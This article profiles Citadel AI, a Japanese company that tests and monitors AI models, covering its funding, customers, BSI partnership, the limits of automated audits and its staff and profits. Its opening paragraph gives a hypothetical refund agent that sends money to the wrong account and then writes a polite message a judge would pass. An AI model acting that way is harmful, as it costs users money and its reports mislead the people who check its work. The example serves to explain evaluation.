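He also said he looked forward to AI tools becoming more "agentic", meaning able to carry out a series of steps on their own, such as searching the web and deciding what to look up next. With an agent, a judge has more to assess than the final answer. For example, a refund agent might send money to the wrong account and then write a polite message, and a judge that read only the message would pass it. By March 2026, Citadel AI was hiring researchers to work on methods for evaluating the safety of agents, including systems of several agents working together.

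## Funding, customers and growth of Citadel AI

### Investment

Investors have put at least 620 million yen into Citadel AI. Before any of them bought shares, the company joined 1stRound, UTokyo IPC's support programme for very young start-ups, which gives teams money and hands-on help without taking shares. By February 2022 the programme had 43 alumni, and UTokyo IPC had since invested in five of them, including Citadel AI, from its newest fund, according to UTokyo IPC's *The second fund of UTokyo Innovation Platform Co. comes to final closing* (2022). In the same release, UTokyo IPC describes both founders as alumni of the University of Tokyo, which in Song's case probably refers to his year as a research student.

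Citadel AI raised 100 million yen (about $900,000) in a seed round from UTokyo IPC and the venture capital firm ANRI. The company dates the round to September 2021, and Global University Venturing reported it on 4 October. Citadel AI planned to hire more engineers before officially launching Radar, its monitoring product, in spring 2022.

The drinks group Suntory had also bought a stake by October 2022, according to the University of Tokyo feature, which does not give the stake's size. It was probably small, because JETRO still put the total raised at 100 million yen in March 2023.

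Citadel AI raised 520 million yen in its Series A, the first larger round after seed funding, to move into generative AI and sell more abroad. The company dates the round to June 2023, while the investment database Preqin gives 12 July. The dates for the seed round differ in a similar way, so the company may have closed the Series A in June and announced it in July.

Preqin names Suntory and UTokyo IPC as returning investors and Coral Capital and Mitsubishi UFJ Capital as new ones, but its separate list of current investors leaves out both new firms. Compalyze (2026), a Japanese company database, includes them in an AI-written profile. Coral Capital's news page also has a Nikkei article about Citadel AI, which indirectly suggests that Coral invested. Both firms probably took part, but the evidence comes mainly from databases rather than from an announcement by the company or its investors.

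No later round is on record, and the company's accounts make a large undisclosed one before September 2025 unlikely. Citadel AI's equity (its assets minus its debts) was about 643 million yen that month, according to Compalyze's figures. The two known rounds account for 620 million yen of this, and four years of profits and losses add a net 8 million. The remaining 15 million or so would be the founders' own capital and any separate investment by Suntory, minus any losses from the company's first months.

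### Trials and customers

Companies began trying Citadel AI's software before the seed round. Kobayashi told The Bridge in 2021 that more than ten were trialing Radar and that over 100 others were in talks. There is no public figure for how many became paying customers.

Suntory, the earliest named customer, was using Citadel AI's products on several AI systems by 2022, including one that forecasts pallet collection. Such forecasts are prone to data drift because drink sales change with the weather and shoppers' habits. In early 2023, Citadel AI said that Suntory had adopted its software as a quality tool across the group. This shows that a large company used the software in real operations, but Suntory was also a shareholder, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected company's would be. Neither account includes a figure for how much the forecasts improved.

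NTT Data first worked with Citadel AI in 2022, when the two companies tested Radar on public financial data. They concluded that Radar could detect problems in a model and help keep it stable, but the test does not show how it would perform on a bank's own data. NTT Data later used Lens, Citadel AI's testing product, on its in-house search system, which is better evidence that it found the software useful.

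Banks and insurers took longer to appear among the named customers. In July 2024 Citadel AI listed them as target markets where AI mistakes are unacceptable, alongside carmakers, manufacturers and health care. The insurance group Tokio Marine adopted the software in March 2026. Compalyze describes this as the first full-scale adoption in the financial industry, so any earlier use by banks or insurers was presumably limited. Ono Pharmaceutical also moved to full adoption that month, to oversee its use of generative AI, according to Washinmura's *Citadel AI Fully Deploys AI Governance Tool at Ono Pharmaceutical* (2026). The claims that these adoptions were the first in their industries appear to come from Citadel AI.

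Other companies help sell or extend the software. Groovenauts, which offers a cloud service for building AI, linked its service to Lens so that users could check their models. NS Solutions, a Japanese IT company, became a sales partner in November 2025. Such deals can bring in customers, but the partners do not necessarily use the product themselves.

Citadel AI had supported more than 50 "customers and projects" worldwide by September 2025, according to its profile at the Coalition for Health AI. Its main product is a 12-month licence priced by the number of users, but it also sells short trial projects to the coalition's members. Since one customer can also have several projects, the company may have had far fewer than 50 subscribers. The number of customers who renew their licence would be a better measure of demand, but the company has not published it.

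### The partnership with BSI

In April 2023 Citadel AI announced a partnership with BSI, the British Standards Institution, which develops standards and checks whether products and organisations meet them. L Marks, a firm that matches large organisations with start-ups, had brought the two together.

BSI wanted to use the software when assessing other companies' AI systems. It planned to test them for fairness, bias and robustness (how well a model performs on altered or unexpected inputs) and to generate reports to support its assessments. The partners would begin with health care, then move to cars and biometric identification. Song said BSI shared Citadel AI's mission of "making the world's AI systems more reliable".

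BSI was preparing for the European Union's AI law, then still a draft. It wanted to become a notified body for AI, an organisation that an EU country authorises to check certain high-risk products before they go on sale. In July 2024 Citadel AI still described BSI as preparing to become an AI certification body. By October 2025 the company said that BSI had adopted Lens for technical reviews of high-risk AI. Using Lens does not itself authorise BSI to approve products under EU law.

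In a case study for the British government, Citadel AI says Lens can test against two documents: ISO/IEC TR 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems and AI-assisted decisions. Citadel AI calls both standards, but "TR" stands for technical report. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, use technical reports to describe methods and current knowledge, and the reports set no requirements that a model could pass or fail.

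### What an automated test can tell an auditor

Suppose a developer asks an auditor to assess a model that detects an eye disease in scans. In the test data, the model finds the disease in 285 of 300 affected men (95%) and 36 of 40 affected women (90%). Software can calculate these rates quickly and in the same way for every applicant, and can repeat the test after the developer changes the model. This is better than relying on the developer's own figures.

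However, the auditor cannot yet conclude that the model works less well for women. With only 40 women in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 percentage points in their favour to 15 points against them. More scans would narrow that range, but someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias but doesn't set that limit.

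Robustness tests have a similar limit. If the software adds random noise to 3,000 scans that the model had classified correctly, and the model still classifies them all correctly, the auditor can be fairly confident that this noise would cause errors in fewer than one such scan in 1,000. But the result may not hold for a new brand of scanner, which might distort images differently. It is also weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because random noise would almost never produce the precise changes that a tool like adversarial.js calculates.

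An auditor also has to ask where the scans came from. Citadel AI tests models on data that its customers provide, and it sells the same software to developers and auditors. A developer can therefore run the tests first and fix the problems they reveal, so the auditor needs some scans the developer hasn't tested on, just as a team calibrating an LLM judge needs fresh answers.

An auditor cannot answer every question by testing a model. The EU's rules for high-risk AI also cover documentation, risk management and human oversight, and tests cannot show, for example, whether a doctor has time to question the model's diagnosis. According to its profile at the Coalition for Health AI, Citadel AI does not certify regulatory approval, but its reports can serve as supporting evidence.

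The profile also presents Citadel AI as independent because it sells no clinical models and owns no stake in its customers' AI products. But customers can own part of Citadel AI, as Suntory does. An auditor assessing a shareholder's model would have reason to disclose the connection, even if the software treats every model the same way.

### Work with public bodies

Citadel AI's work with governments began with explaining the problem and later included government-funded research. On 3 February 2023, it presented its products to a Japanese economy ministry panel on putting AI principles into practice. It described audits and continuous monitoring as important safeguards and offered Lens and Radar as ways to automate them. It also claimed that Lens cut testing time by 95%, but gave no basis for the figure in its slides. The presentation did not amount to government approval.

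By March 2024, Citadel AI had said it was taking part in the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for AI testing and standards. Ryu's 2025 slides show that it did so as a member of the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. Membership did not mean that the institute had tested Lens. The US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

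Citadel AI and RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, developed AnswerCarefully, a public dataset for checking whether language models give safe and appropriate answers in Japanese. They released it in April 2024. In 2025 NEDO, the Japanese research and development agency, chose Citadel AI for an AI safety project alongside the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and the company Corpy.

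In its interviews with companies for that project, Citadel AI also found that generative AI demonstrations were easy to build but hard to turn into working services. Many companies had a single small team overseeing AI for the whole business and did not know how much testing was enough. Citadel AI decided to build its own AI agent and publish the whole process, including its test data, so that other companies could copy the early steps. According to Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans* (2026), the project's members published guidelines and evaluation protocols in May 2026 covering AI systems from planning to operation. Two months later, Citadel AI joined a Cabinet Office study on building facilities for evaluating AI.

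The Coalition for Health AI, a private group and not a regulator, certified Citadel AI as a provider of "AI assurance resources" in October 2025. The certification applies to Citadel AI as a supplier, not to the medical models it tests. Citadel AI's Lens is also listed in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogue of AI tools, but this means less than the certification. The OECD's entry, *Citadel Lens*, carries a disclaimer that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools in the catalogue, and it lists no examples of anyone using Lens.

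### Staff and profits

Compalyze counts 14 people enrolled in the company's social insurance in May 2025, 19 in July 2026 and 23 in September 2026. Song's team of four in September 2022 included only technical staff, so total headcount has grown less than comparing 4 with 23 suggests. Rocketlist, a job site, lists 15 employees but gives no date. The insurance figure is the best available for 2026, although it may leave out contractors and some part-time staff.

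Citadel AI lost 33 million yen in the year to September 2022 and 44 million the next year. It then made 12 million yen in profit in 2024 and 73 million in 2025, which may explain why it has not needed another funding round. Compalyze does not break down the company's income, so it is unclear how much of the profit came from software licences and how much from commissioned research.

In May 2026 Citadel AI launched Lens Governance, which connects the teams that build AI with those that oversee its risks. In June it brought back the name Citadel Radar for a new product that monitors generative AI applications and acts as a firewall for them.
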